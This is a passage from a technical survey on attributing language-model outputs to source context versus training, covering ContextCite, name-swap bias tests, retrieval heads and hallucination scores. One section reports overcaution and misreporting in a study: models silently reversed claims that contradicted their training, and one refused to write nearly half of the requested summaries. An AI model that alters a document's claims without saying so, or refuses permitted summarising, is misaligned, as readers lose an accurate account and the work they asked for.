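Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that shortcuts like these come with no guarantee of accuracy. They prove that a number of model runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε is enough to estimate all leave-one-out scores to within an error ε, however long the prompt is. The proof assumes that the model's output responds smoothly as the experimenter gradually fades tokens out. They found signs of this smoothness in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a simple retrieval task.

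### Context attribution in large language models

Researchers who work on prompted models call this problem context attribution. Some keep Xu and Durrett's two steps. PECoRe, the translation framework by Sarti and colleagues, first compares predictions with and without context, then links each context-dependent word to the context words that explain it. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) extends this method, under the name MIRAGE, to answers based on retrieved documents. MIRAGE finds the answer tokens whose predictions shift when the documents are present and traces the shift to document tokens, for example with gradients. The paper contrasts this with having a separate model choose the citations, which finds passages that plausibly support an answer but may not have produced it.

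Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, work with sentences and remove many at once. To explain one statement in a summary, they create 32 shortened versions of the article, in which each sentence stays with a probability of one half. They measure the statement's probability p for each version and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. They then fit a linear formula,

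log-odds ≈ c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it didn't. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter to a statement. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

The 32 runs can also cover every other statement in the summary. For an article of 100 sentences, this is about a third of the runs that leave-one-out needs. For news it saves almost none, since the CNN/DailyMail articles in the tests averaged 32 sentences. Removing sentences at random also helps when two sentences contain the same fact. Both will be missing from about a quarter of the shortened articles, so ContextCite can detect an effect that leave-one-out misses. This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. If any one of m copies is enough, a given copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, which has a probability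 of (1/2)^(m − 1), or one in 16 for five copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to become unreliable in such cases and suggest testing it on a few extra removals.

They point out several other limits. Removing a sentence can change what a pronoun in the next sentence refers to. A statement can also depend on the source only through the prefix, as "Khan" did after "Sadiq", so if a summary says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the second sentence. The researchers also tried single words as the unit. They suspect words depend on each other more than sentences do, which would make a linear formula a poorer fit.

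Attention can be more useful than in Xu and Durrett's test if the experimenter learns how much weight to give each head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry removed random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and weighted each attention head by how well it predicted the effects. This took about 64,000 runs of the model but had to be done only once, and scoring a new text then took less than half the time of a single run. The results were about as good as those of methods that need many removals for each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the heads worked badly. The weighted scores only predict the effects of removal, so they miss any influence that removal would miss.

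### Tests on summaries

Most of this work concerns question answering, but researchers have also tested several of the methods on news summaries. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to summarise up to 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles in at most three sentences, and attributed each summary sentence separately. Across summarisation and question answering, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so its success on one model may not carry over to another.

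*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three other methods on the CNN/DailyMail validation set. Two of these, AttriBoT and the long-context method TracLLM, use leave-one-out scores. The third, *TokenShapley* (2025), averages a token's contribution over different subsets of the context and estimates it from the model's internal states. The "prediction score" below is the rank correlation (at most 1) between the effects a method predicts for random removals and the actual effects. The "drop" is the fall in the summary's log probability when the top-ranked sentence is removed.

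| Method | Prediction score, Llama 3 8B | Prediction score, Qwen 3 8B | Drop, Llama 3 8B | Drop, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.94 | 0.94 | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| AttriBoT | 0.85 | 0.87 | 52.5 | 104.9 |
| TracLLM | 0.82 | 0.74 | 42.8 | 87.2 |
| TokenShapley | 0.26 | 0.31 | 6.8 | 13.0 |

ContextCite is best at predicting the effects of random removals, while on Qwen, AttriBoT is much better at finding the single most important sentence. Trinh and colleagues point out that each method does well on the measure that resembles its own procedure. ContextCite learns from random removals, and AttriBoT removes one sentence at a time. The scores are good evidence that these methods predict how deleting text will change a summary, but they aren't independent evidence about where the summary's words came from.

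Another kind of test compares the source sentences a method chooses with a list of correct ones. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which uses attention to trace clinical summaries to their sources, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, list the source sentences that support each part of a summary. This tests whether a method finds supporting sentences, but a method could score well by choosing the sentence that most resembles the summary, whether or not the summariser relied on it.

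*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that records its sources before writing the summary, which avoids having to trace them afterwards. The system breaks several documents into short claims, stores the exact passage behind each, and writes the summary from a selection of claims. For facts that appear in several documents, recall of the sources rose from 38% to 64%, and people checked a claim in less than a third of the time. But a language model still rewrites the claims as sentences, so it remains unclear whether a given token came from the claims or from training.

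### Repeated facts and facts the model already knows

Removing one passage at a time can miss the source of a word when the document repeats the relevant fact, as real documents often do. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of questions about long visual documents, masked one region containing the relevant fact and then masked every such region. It reports that, even at the low end of the error margin, more than 22% of correct answers survived the single mask but failed when all copies were hidden. Random masks of the same size changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of answers.

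Dividing credit between copies is partly a matter of choice. In the invented example, integrated gradients gave each clue half the credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that credits a passage only with what the rest of the context can't supply, so exact duplicates get very little. This method is useful for finding sentences to delete, but it would mislead someone checking whether a summary used its source.

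Trinh's team measured sufficiency and necessity separately on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. For Qwen 3 32B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that all six passages added, but removing it lost only 7%. "Minister" and "Cameron" showed the same pattern. Here, the model could rely on the other passages or on its training when the top passage was removed.

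To see the effect of training, they fine-tuned the models on the source documents of three of the six passages. Scores from the three removal-based methods fell, and the rankings changed considerably for every method. They then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is somewhat unfair, because a model can rely on a passage in its prompt even if it saw the same text in training. Still, it shows that you can't tell from a low score whether the model ignored a passage or already knew its content.

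Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had better labels, because they changed a fact in the retrieved documents and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They then tested how well various scores separated answers taken from the documents from answers taken from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a score correctly orders a random pair containing one answer of each type, so 0.5 is guesswork. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models, and ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51. Comparing the prediction for the disputed token with and without all the documents did better, averaging 0.79.

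Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for one answer without adding support for another. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same answer, that answer's probability barely falls, regardless of where the model got it. Altering the passage adds support for a different answer, so the model has to choose between the two.

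## Altering the source to see whether the summary follows

To find out where BART got the surname "Khan", an experimenter can change "Mr Khan" in the article to, say, "Mr Ahmed" and have BART summarise it again. Removing the article couldn't show this, because BART predicts "Khan" with or without the article. If the new summary mentions Ahmed, BART has followed the article. If it still mentions Khan, the name must have come from training, because the article no longer contains it. The test needs only the finished summary, so it also works on commercial models that don't show users probabilities.

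### Biographies with swapped names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, ran such a test on nationality. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries. Each paragraph gives the person's full name and nationality. The researchers replaced the name with that of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. They sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and summarised them with BART and PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on XSum. They counted a summary as wrong if it gave the nationality of the new name's real owner instead of the one in the text.

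In one biography, the researchers changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara but left the description of him as a former athlete from France. In BART's summary, he was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography doesn't mention his birthplace or his parents. The French mother probably comes from the biography's reference to France, so even this sentence seems to combine the source with training.

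In another example, the article describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris, but BART's summary begins "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers". The article also mentions the writer's interest in Confucian culture, which may have made Korea more likely, so this example is not clear evidence that BART drew on its training.

The table shows how often the summaries gave the wrong nationality and how well each model could predict a person's country before fine-tuning. To test the latter, Ladhak's team gave each pre-trained model the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of", followed by a blank, and checked whether it ranked the right country first.

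| Origin of the name | BART: wrong summaries | PEGASUS: wrong summaries | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

The more strongly a pre-trained model linked names to a country, the more often its summaries gave that nationality contrary to the text. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both models. BART made fewer mistakes when it was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times summaries, but the correlations were even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94, which is good evidence that the associations come from pre-training. A strong association doesn't always lead to errors, though. BART guessed the country for over a third of African names, yet it rarely got the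 nationality wrong in summaries with those names.

PEGASUS probably made fewer mistakes because it copies more. Its fragments had an average density of 8.5, compared with 2.0 for BART, and a summariser that copies "former athlete from France" can't get the nationality wrong. A summary that mentions no nationality also counts as correct, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the model took the nationality from the text.

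The rest of the article also affects how often BART gets the nationality wrong. When the researchers put a European name into the biography of someone from Asia or Africa, it did so in 21% of summaries, compared with 6% when they put one into the biography of an American or European.

### Memory of people or associations with names

Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so BART may have memorised that the real Naoki Tsukahara is Japanese. Ladhak and colleagues doubted this explanation. All the names came from Wikipedia, so memorisation should have produced high error rates for every nationality, not mainly for Asian ones. They also inserted names from outside Wikipedia into the same biographies. The error rates were 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese names, but only 4% for German and 2% for French. BART can hardly have memorised most of these people's nationalities, so it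 must have inferred them from the names.

In the first experiment, the published error rates average 33% for Vietnamese names, 16% for Chinese, 12% for German and 18% for French across all the biographies into which the researchers put those names. Switching to names from outside Wikipedia made almost no difference for Vietnam but greatly reduced the errors for Germany and France. Memory of particular people may explain many of the mistakes with European names, or the new German and French names may have been harder to recognise as German or French.

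### Lower error rates with the same pattern

Ladhak's team also tried adapter tuning, which keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains small modules added between them. This cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Its ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlap with the reference summary, fell slightly, from 36.4 to 35.1, and the model didn't copy longer passages. When the researchers trained only the decoder's last layer, the error rate fell to 4.6%, but the model copied more and its ROUGE-L score fell to 32.6.

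Both methods left the pattern across nationalities largely unchanged. With adapters, the rate was still 12.8% for Asian names and 2.1% for names from the Americas. Pre-training seems to determine which nationality BART associates with a name, while fine-tuning affects how often that association appears in the summary. Fine-tuning may have this effect because XSum's reference summaries often contain unsupported details, and a model that changes less during fine-tuning may learn to add them less often.

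In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 71,763 altered biographies. Their own XSum-tuned BART gave the wrong nationality in 5.6% of summaries, less than half the rate Ladhak's team found with a ready-made version of the model, so the rate can evidently vary a good deal between versions. Asian names again had the highest rate (13.4%). Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder already trained on many kinds of instructions, was wrong only 0.8% of the time. Gupta's team suggest that its instruction training helped, but didn't test this. It might also have copied more or mentioned nationality less.

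They then fine-tuned both models to make them less sensitive to small changes in the input. At each training step, they shifted the encoder's output slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to write the reference summary anyway. BART's error rate fell to 1.8%, compared with 4.0% when they added paraphrased articles to the training data. But its ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Flan-T5's error rate hardly changed, and its ROUGE-1 score fell by two points.

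### Bias that is already in the article

Associations learned in training can also affect what a summary emphasises, but it is harder to tell whether emphasis comes from the summariser or the article. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, counted gendered words such as "mother" and "father" in news articles. Of these words, 62% were male in CNN/DailyMail and 74% in XSum. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words about family.

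To show how this can mislead, they wrote some simple summarisers. One took the first three sentences of every article, so it couldn't add any bias of its own. Another was deliberately sexist, choosing sentences with male words from sports stories and sentences with female words from family stories. A common measure compares the proportions of male and female words in the summaries with an even split, with 0 meaning no bias. On CNN/DailyMail, the first summariser scored 0.12 and the sexist one only 0.02. Adjusting for the gender balance of the articles changed the scores to 0.00 and 0.10, which puts the two in the right order. But a third summariser, which simply took more sentences from sports stories than from family stories, scored 0.14 on the adjusted measure.

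Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, changing first names, pronouns and titles to make the people in them male or female. The versions were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference between their summaries would come from the summariser. They tested BART, PEGASUS and three Llama 2 chat models, and found no evidence that a person's gender affected whether the summary mentioned them.

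The XSum version of BART did, however, describe women as the "first woman" or "first female" in a role 23 times, but used the equivalent phrase for a man only once. It called one executive, Melissa Levin, the company's first female executive, which the article didn't say.

The models also sometimes undid the edits by restoring a person's original name, or by adding a first name where the article had only a surname. Mikhail Gorbachev was the most common unsupported name in summaries by two of the three Llama 2 models. When Steen and Markert checked Llama 2's unsupported names by hand, they could explain most of them this way. A restored first name is strong evidence that the model drew on its training, because the edit had removed that name from the article, although the surname that prompted it was still there.

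Some of BART's additions also came from fine-tuning. The version fine-tuned on XSum named Farai Sevenzo, a columnist from the BBC's series of letters, 352 times in its summaries of these unrelated news articles.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used the same approach on descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council's records, which are very unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in tone, themes or word counts. Gemma, a Google model, put more emphasis on men's physical and mental health and described their needs more directly. Both are open models of similar size released in 2024, yet their results differed, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

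### Claims that contradict a model's training

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tested newer models with 940 pairs of invented documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study. In one version the claim agreed with what models usually learn in training, and in the other it contradicted it. Another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary could add a clearly separate disclaimer and still count as faithful. The paper's measure, the FaithGap, is the difference between the faithfulness rates for the two versions.

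When asked simply for a summary, every model reported claims that agreed with its beliefs more faithfully than claims that contradicted them, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully reporting 99% of the agreeing claims but only 67% of the contradictory ones. Larger models often had larger gaps. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no firm beliefs. This fits the results on names, where errors occurred mainly when the pre-trained association was strong.

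The unfaithful responses included both reversed claims and refusals. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reversed the claim without telling the reader in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet did this in only 1.3% of cases but refused to write a summary in 46.6%. Refusals lower the faithfulness rate, but they aren't summaries written from memory.

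These responses reflect more than facts learned in pre-training. Tulu 3's rate of silent reversal was only 6.2% before direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of training in which a model learns to prefer some responses to others. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models without the safety examples, faithfulness after DPO improved by 7.5 points on safety-related topics but became slightly worse on factual and mathematical claims. Training can therefore override a document either by supplying a different fact or by teaching the model how to handle potentially harmful content.

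The way a document presents its claim also affects the result. The team gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When given a plain request, the models summarised between 37% and 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of the 4,592 total responses, which included those where the models reasoned first, silently reversed a claim. The researchers suggest that informal posts make their claims less forcefully than the invented research reports did.

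### Sorting sentences by whether the source supports them

Editing documents takes work, and a user may want to check a summary of an unaltered text. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a method that needs only the source and the model's output. GPT-4o first splits both texts into short sentences that each state one fact. A second model then scores entailment, or how well each output sentence follows from the source. CoPE counts a sentence that scores above 0.7 as contextual knowledge and any other sentence as parametric knowledge, the usual term for what a model has stored in its weights. The overall score is the percentage of output sentences counted as contextual.

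Tao's team gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article, followed by the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. In English, most models' scores levelled off at 70% to 75% as the researchers supplied more text. The two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55%. All the models used the beginning of the text more than the end, even when the sentences were in random order. Sentences unsupported by the text became more common towards the end of a response.

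That request allows a model to add information from its training. When asked for summaries, Llama 3.2 90B scored 83% on meeting transcripts and 77% on a second dataset.

CoPE's labels show whether the source supports a sentence, not whether the model depended on the source to write it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their "parametric" category includes new inferences as well as memorised facts. A misreading of the source would also fall into it. The article about the London rally mentioned "the prime minister" without naming him, so CoPE might label a sentence about David Cameron as parametric, although BART needed the article to write the name. Conversely, a model that knows a Wikipedia article well could write a sentence from memory, and CoPE would label it as contextual because the text supports it.

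The team's accuracy check doesn't cover such cases. They mixed ten sentences from the source with five on unrelated topics, and CoPE's average score in English was 66.9%, almost exactly the correct 66.7%. Unrelated sentences are much easier to recognise than plausible additions on the same subject.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of where the supported sentences came from. For 20 topics, they swapped names in every sentence of the source to make it false. GPT-4o's score fell from 72% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell the most, from 76% to 65%. If the models had written most of the supported sentences from memory, those sentences would no longer have matched the source and the scores would have fallen much further. The models must therefore have taken most of their supported sentences from the source, at least when working from the altered texts.

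A label for a whole sentence also can't show where each word came from. When BART wrote that Atherton had won the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", the article contained the title but not "UCI". CoPE would give that whole fact one label. Splitting the text into smaller statements doesn't solve this, because the unsupported token is part of a name.

### What else an edit changes

Replacing a name can make a document implausible. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of edited passages for question answering, replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout one passage, which produced "Amritsar, Illinois" and "the Amritsar White Sox". A model that then writes "Chicago" may have used the passage and corrected an apparent mistake. Changing a name to another plausible one, or inventing a whole document as Zahraei's team did, avoids some of this problem.

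An edit also changes the wording, and a model may react to that rather than to the changed fact. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measured this with a version of the test that requires token probabilities. They kept the summary fixed, changed one fact in the source, and recorded how much less probable the summary became:

Δ = (average log probability with the original source) − (average log probability with the edited source)

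One edit changed "nearly three quarters" of primary schools to "nearly two thirds". If a summary contains the fact, the edit should make that summary less probable, and Δ should be large. If the summary leaves the fact out, Δ should be small. To detect such omissions in meeting summaries, the researchers used 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. Averaged over up to three edits for each fact, Δ distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 on four models, where 0.5 is chance. A single edit scored 0.71 to 0.78 when it changed the fact being tested but at most 0.55 when it changed a different fact, which shows that the models were responding to the specific part of the source that was edited.

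But rewording the passage without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62. Much of the model's response was therefore to the wording. Anyone who tests a model with an edited fact should also try a paraphrase that keeps the fact, to see how much the output changes from rewording alone.

In these tests, deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, whereas Abbas's team had found deletion a poor guide. The results probably differ because Abbas's team used questions that the models could also answer from their training. A model is unlikely to have learned in training what people said at a particular meeting, so it has nothing to put in place of a deleted fact.

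The instructions can affect the result as much as the edit does. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models questions about news events and gave them passages that supported a false answer. When the prompt told o4-mini to settle any conflict by giving the answer it believed, it gave the false answer 34% of the time for events before its training data ended. This rose to 87% when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or decline. For later events, which o4-mini was unlikely to know about, it gave the false answer 81% of the time even with the first prompt. The study tested question answering rather than summarisation, but a request for a summary also leaves open what to do about a statement that looks wrong. A conflict test therefore measures how a model behaves with a particular instruction and level of prior knowledge.

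### When source and training agree

A more basic limit is that these tests make the source disagree with training, while in many real summaries the two agree. If BART writes "Ahmed" after the edit, that shows it can take the surname from the article. But it could write "Khan" from training alone, so it may not use the original article for the surname at all. A model that always copies surnames would give the same test result as one that copies only unexpected ones.

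Results from a failed test are also hard to generalise to ordinary documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreported or refused to report a third of the claims that contradicted its training, but it may have read those documents as closely as the ones that matched its training and overridden only the contradictory claims. The small gaps on unsettled questions suggest that models do read the documents, since training gives them no obvious claim to report instead, but this evidence is less direct for claims that match a model's training.

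The uncertainty is greatest for famous books such as *Hamlet*, where Gemini's summaries from memory often won in Fu and colleagues' comparison. An experimenter could give Gemini a version of the play in which Hamlet survives and see whether the summary includes the new ending. Even if it did, Gemini might still rely mostly on memory when summarising the play as Shakespeare wrote it.

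## Looking inside the model for copying and recall

When the article and training both make "Khan" the likely next word, BART's output doesn't show which of them it used. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look inside the model for parts that copy from the text and parts that supply stored knowledge, and check which were active when the model produced a word.

A transformer keeps a vector for every token position and updates it layer by layer. In simplified form, each layer computes

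new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update.

The attention update is the sum of what the layer's attention heads bring in from other positions. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. Information from the source can reach that position only through attention, whereas many researchers regard the feed-forward networks as the main store of facts learned in training. The evidence is mixed on whether the roles divide neatly, with attention supplying content from the source and the feed-forward networks supplying facts from training.

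### The induction pattern

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces to a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose each word is one token, the source is "Ana Delgado opened the bridge on Monday", and the summary so far is "The bridge was opened by Ana".

1. As the model reads the source, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Delgado" now records that the previous token was "Ana".
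2. The model reaches "Ana" in the summary. In a later layer, the induction head looks for positions that record "Ana" as the previous token, and puts most of its attention on "Delgado".
3. The head copies "Delgado" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The mechanism can repeat arbitrary sequences, so the model needn't have seen the name in training. It also matches the attention pattern that Xu's team observed in BART and PEGASUS when entropy was low.

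An induction head can copy from any earlier text. If the summary has already mentioned Ana Delgado, the head may take the surname from there rather than from the source. Literal matching also can't explain why BART wrote "Cameron" after "David", because the article called him only "the prime minister".

Some copying relies on approximate matches. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that researchers tested larger models by disabling the 1% or 3% of heads that were best at finding earlier occurrences of a token. They concluded that the models needed these heads to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that the heads also respond to approximate matches.

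In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word instead of its individual tokens. These heads matter for tasks such as translating single words. When the team disabled the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A reworded phrase in a summary may therefore have come from the source through a process much like copying, even though it would look new in a count of shared words.

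### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for attention heads that fetch a particular passage from a long text. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question that only this sentence answers. One needle was that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

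A head counts as copying a token if the position that receives most of its attention lies in the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. The head's score is

retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (all tokens in the needle).

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu's team averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

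In each model, 3% to 6% of the heads were retrieval heads, while 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. A model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same retrieval heads, with a correlation above 0.8 between the heads' scores. The correlation was below 0.1 between unrelated model families. Pre-training therefore seems to create these heads, and fine-tuned models keep using them.

The team then disabled retrieval heads to see whether the models needed them. Disabling the top 50 lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. A model that had lost some of its retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With all of them disabled, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, roughly what one would expect it to say about San Francisco if it had never seen the needle.

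Disabling retrieval heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, but made little difference when the model answered directly from stored knowledge. These results are good evidence that retrieval heads carry information from the text to the output and play little part in recall.

However, the score detects only exact copying. A head that carried information from "prime minister" to the point where BART wrote "Cameron" would score zero for that token, as would a head that helped turn "victorious" into "beat".

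### Different heads for different tokens

A model doesn't use all its retrieval heads for every token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition to one token at a time. The last column of the table compares the heads active for one token with those active for the next. It gives the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 would mean that the same heads were active for both tokens.

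| Model | Active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Similarity between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

Figures from Lin, Li and colleagues show that a fixed list of 100 retrieval heads would capture most of this activity in Llama 3.1 8B, although they conclude that even a long list would miss most of it. The similarity between the active heads and the 100 highest-scoring heads was only 0.124, but with 13 heads active on average, it could not have exceeded 0.13 even if every active head had been on the list. At least 95% of the active heads must therefore have been among the top 100. For a list of 20 heads, where the similarity was 0.35, the same calculation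 guarantees only 54%. The active heads do change from token to token, but mostly within about a tenth of the model's heads.

The team also tested whether the heads active for a given token mattered more than the usual ones. They ran the model once to see which heads were copying, disabled those, and had the model predict the token again. This did far more damage than disabling a similar number of top-ranked or random heads. Disabling 20 of the active heads reduced Llama's accuracy from 100% to zero. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the method picks the heads that are attending to the right answer at that moment. Still, anyone explaining one word of a summary should look at the heads active for that word rather than rely on a short list made in advance.

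The share of heads that count as copying also depends on the threshold researchers choose. In Wu and colleagues' tests, between 25% and 52% of heads copied something but scored below 0.1. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads from a model starting with the weakest copiers. The model's total copying ability declined almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little.

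### Heads that read and heads that recall

Some attention heads seem to supply knowledge from training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer questions using retrieved documents. They used an attribution method to identify in-context heads, which process the instructions and find relevant information in the prompt, and parametric heads, which store facts about how entities such as people and places are related. They influenced the models' answers by changing these heads' attention weights, and used their findings to trace the knowledge behind an answer to its source.

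Of the methods in this area, distinguishing in-context heads from parametric heads comes closest to answering the question about "Khan". An experimenter could check which kind of head raised the surname's probability, even though the output would be the same either way. If both did, the experimenter still wouldn't know which the model needed. Parametric heads also show that attention does more than read from the context, so the neat division between attention and the feed-forward networks can't be quite right.

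*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) partly supports the distinction between the two kinds of head. It covers newer model designs, some of which combine attention with other mechanisms. All but one of the models used different heads for tasks that depend on stored knowledge and tasks that depend on understanding the prompt. The heads for stored knowledge were few and consistent, while those for using the prompt varied more. If summarisation models are similar, the heads for stored knowledge will be easier to list than those for using the source text.

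### Scoring the use of the source and of stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) scored reading and recall separately in *ReDeEP* and used the two scores to detect hallucinations in text based on supplied documents.

The context score belongs to an attention head. For the token that the model is writing, the method takes the 10% of source tokens that receive most of the head's attention and averages their vectors from the last layer. With e for this average and x for the last-layer vector of the token being written,

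context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The stored-knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward network. A technique called the logit lens converts a vector from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. The method does this just before and just after the network's update. If P and Q are the two predictions and M is their average,

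stored-knowledge score = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the network leaves the prediction unchanged. Unlike ordinary KL divergence, it has an upper limit. The two scores are then combined for each token:

hallucination score = α × (stored-knowledge scores of selected layers) − β × (context scores of selected heads),

where α and β are positive weights.

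Sun and colleagues first compared the scores in Llama 2 7B's faithful and hallucinated responses from RAGTruth, a hand-labelled dataset of question answering, descriptions of data and news summaries. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher in the faithful responses. The feed-forward networks in later layers had higher stored-knowledge scores in the hallucinated responses. The researchers also scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, made the updates of five feed-forward networks ten times as large. Both changes reduced the probability of the faithful responses more than the same changes to nearby parts of the model did.

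The table shows how well the token-level scores detected hallucinated responses in RAGTruth, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Stored-knowledge score only | Context score only | Both scores | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

Adding the stored-knowledge score to the context score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On the two Llama 2 models, a competing method does almost as well as both scores together.

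The scores are weaker evidence of where a word came from than their names suggest. The context score measures whether the written word resembles the source words the head attended to. A model that wrote "Khan" from memory could still get a high context score if the article contained that name. The stored-knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changed the prediction, but the network also processes what attention brings in from the source.

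In a further check, Sun's team selected faithful responses that the model could also have produced without the documents. Stored-knowledge scores were lower for these than for hallucinations, so the score doesn't reveal when the model is using memory that agrees with the source. The team describes both scores as approximate.

### When the source gets attention but the output is wrong

A low context score could mean that the model attended to the wrong passage, or that it attended to the right one but failed to use it. To find out which was more common, Sun and colleagues took Llama 2 7B's hallucinations and had GPT-4o judge whether the passage with the most attention was the relevant one. It was in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right passage without using it. By contrast, in the needle tests by Wu's team, which were a very different task, retrieval heads mostly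 attended to the first token of the input when a model hallucinated.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured what a passage adds to the prediction. An attention update is a sum over heads and positions, so they could isolate the part that comes from one passage:

contribution = Σ (attention weight on a token) × (information the head takes from that token),

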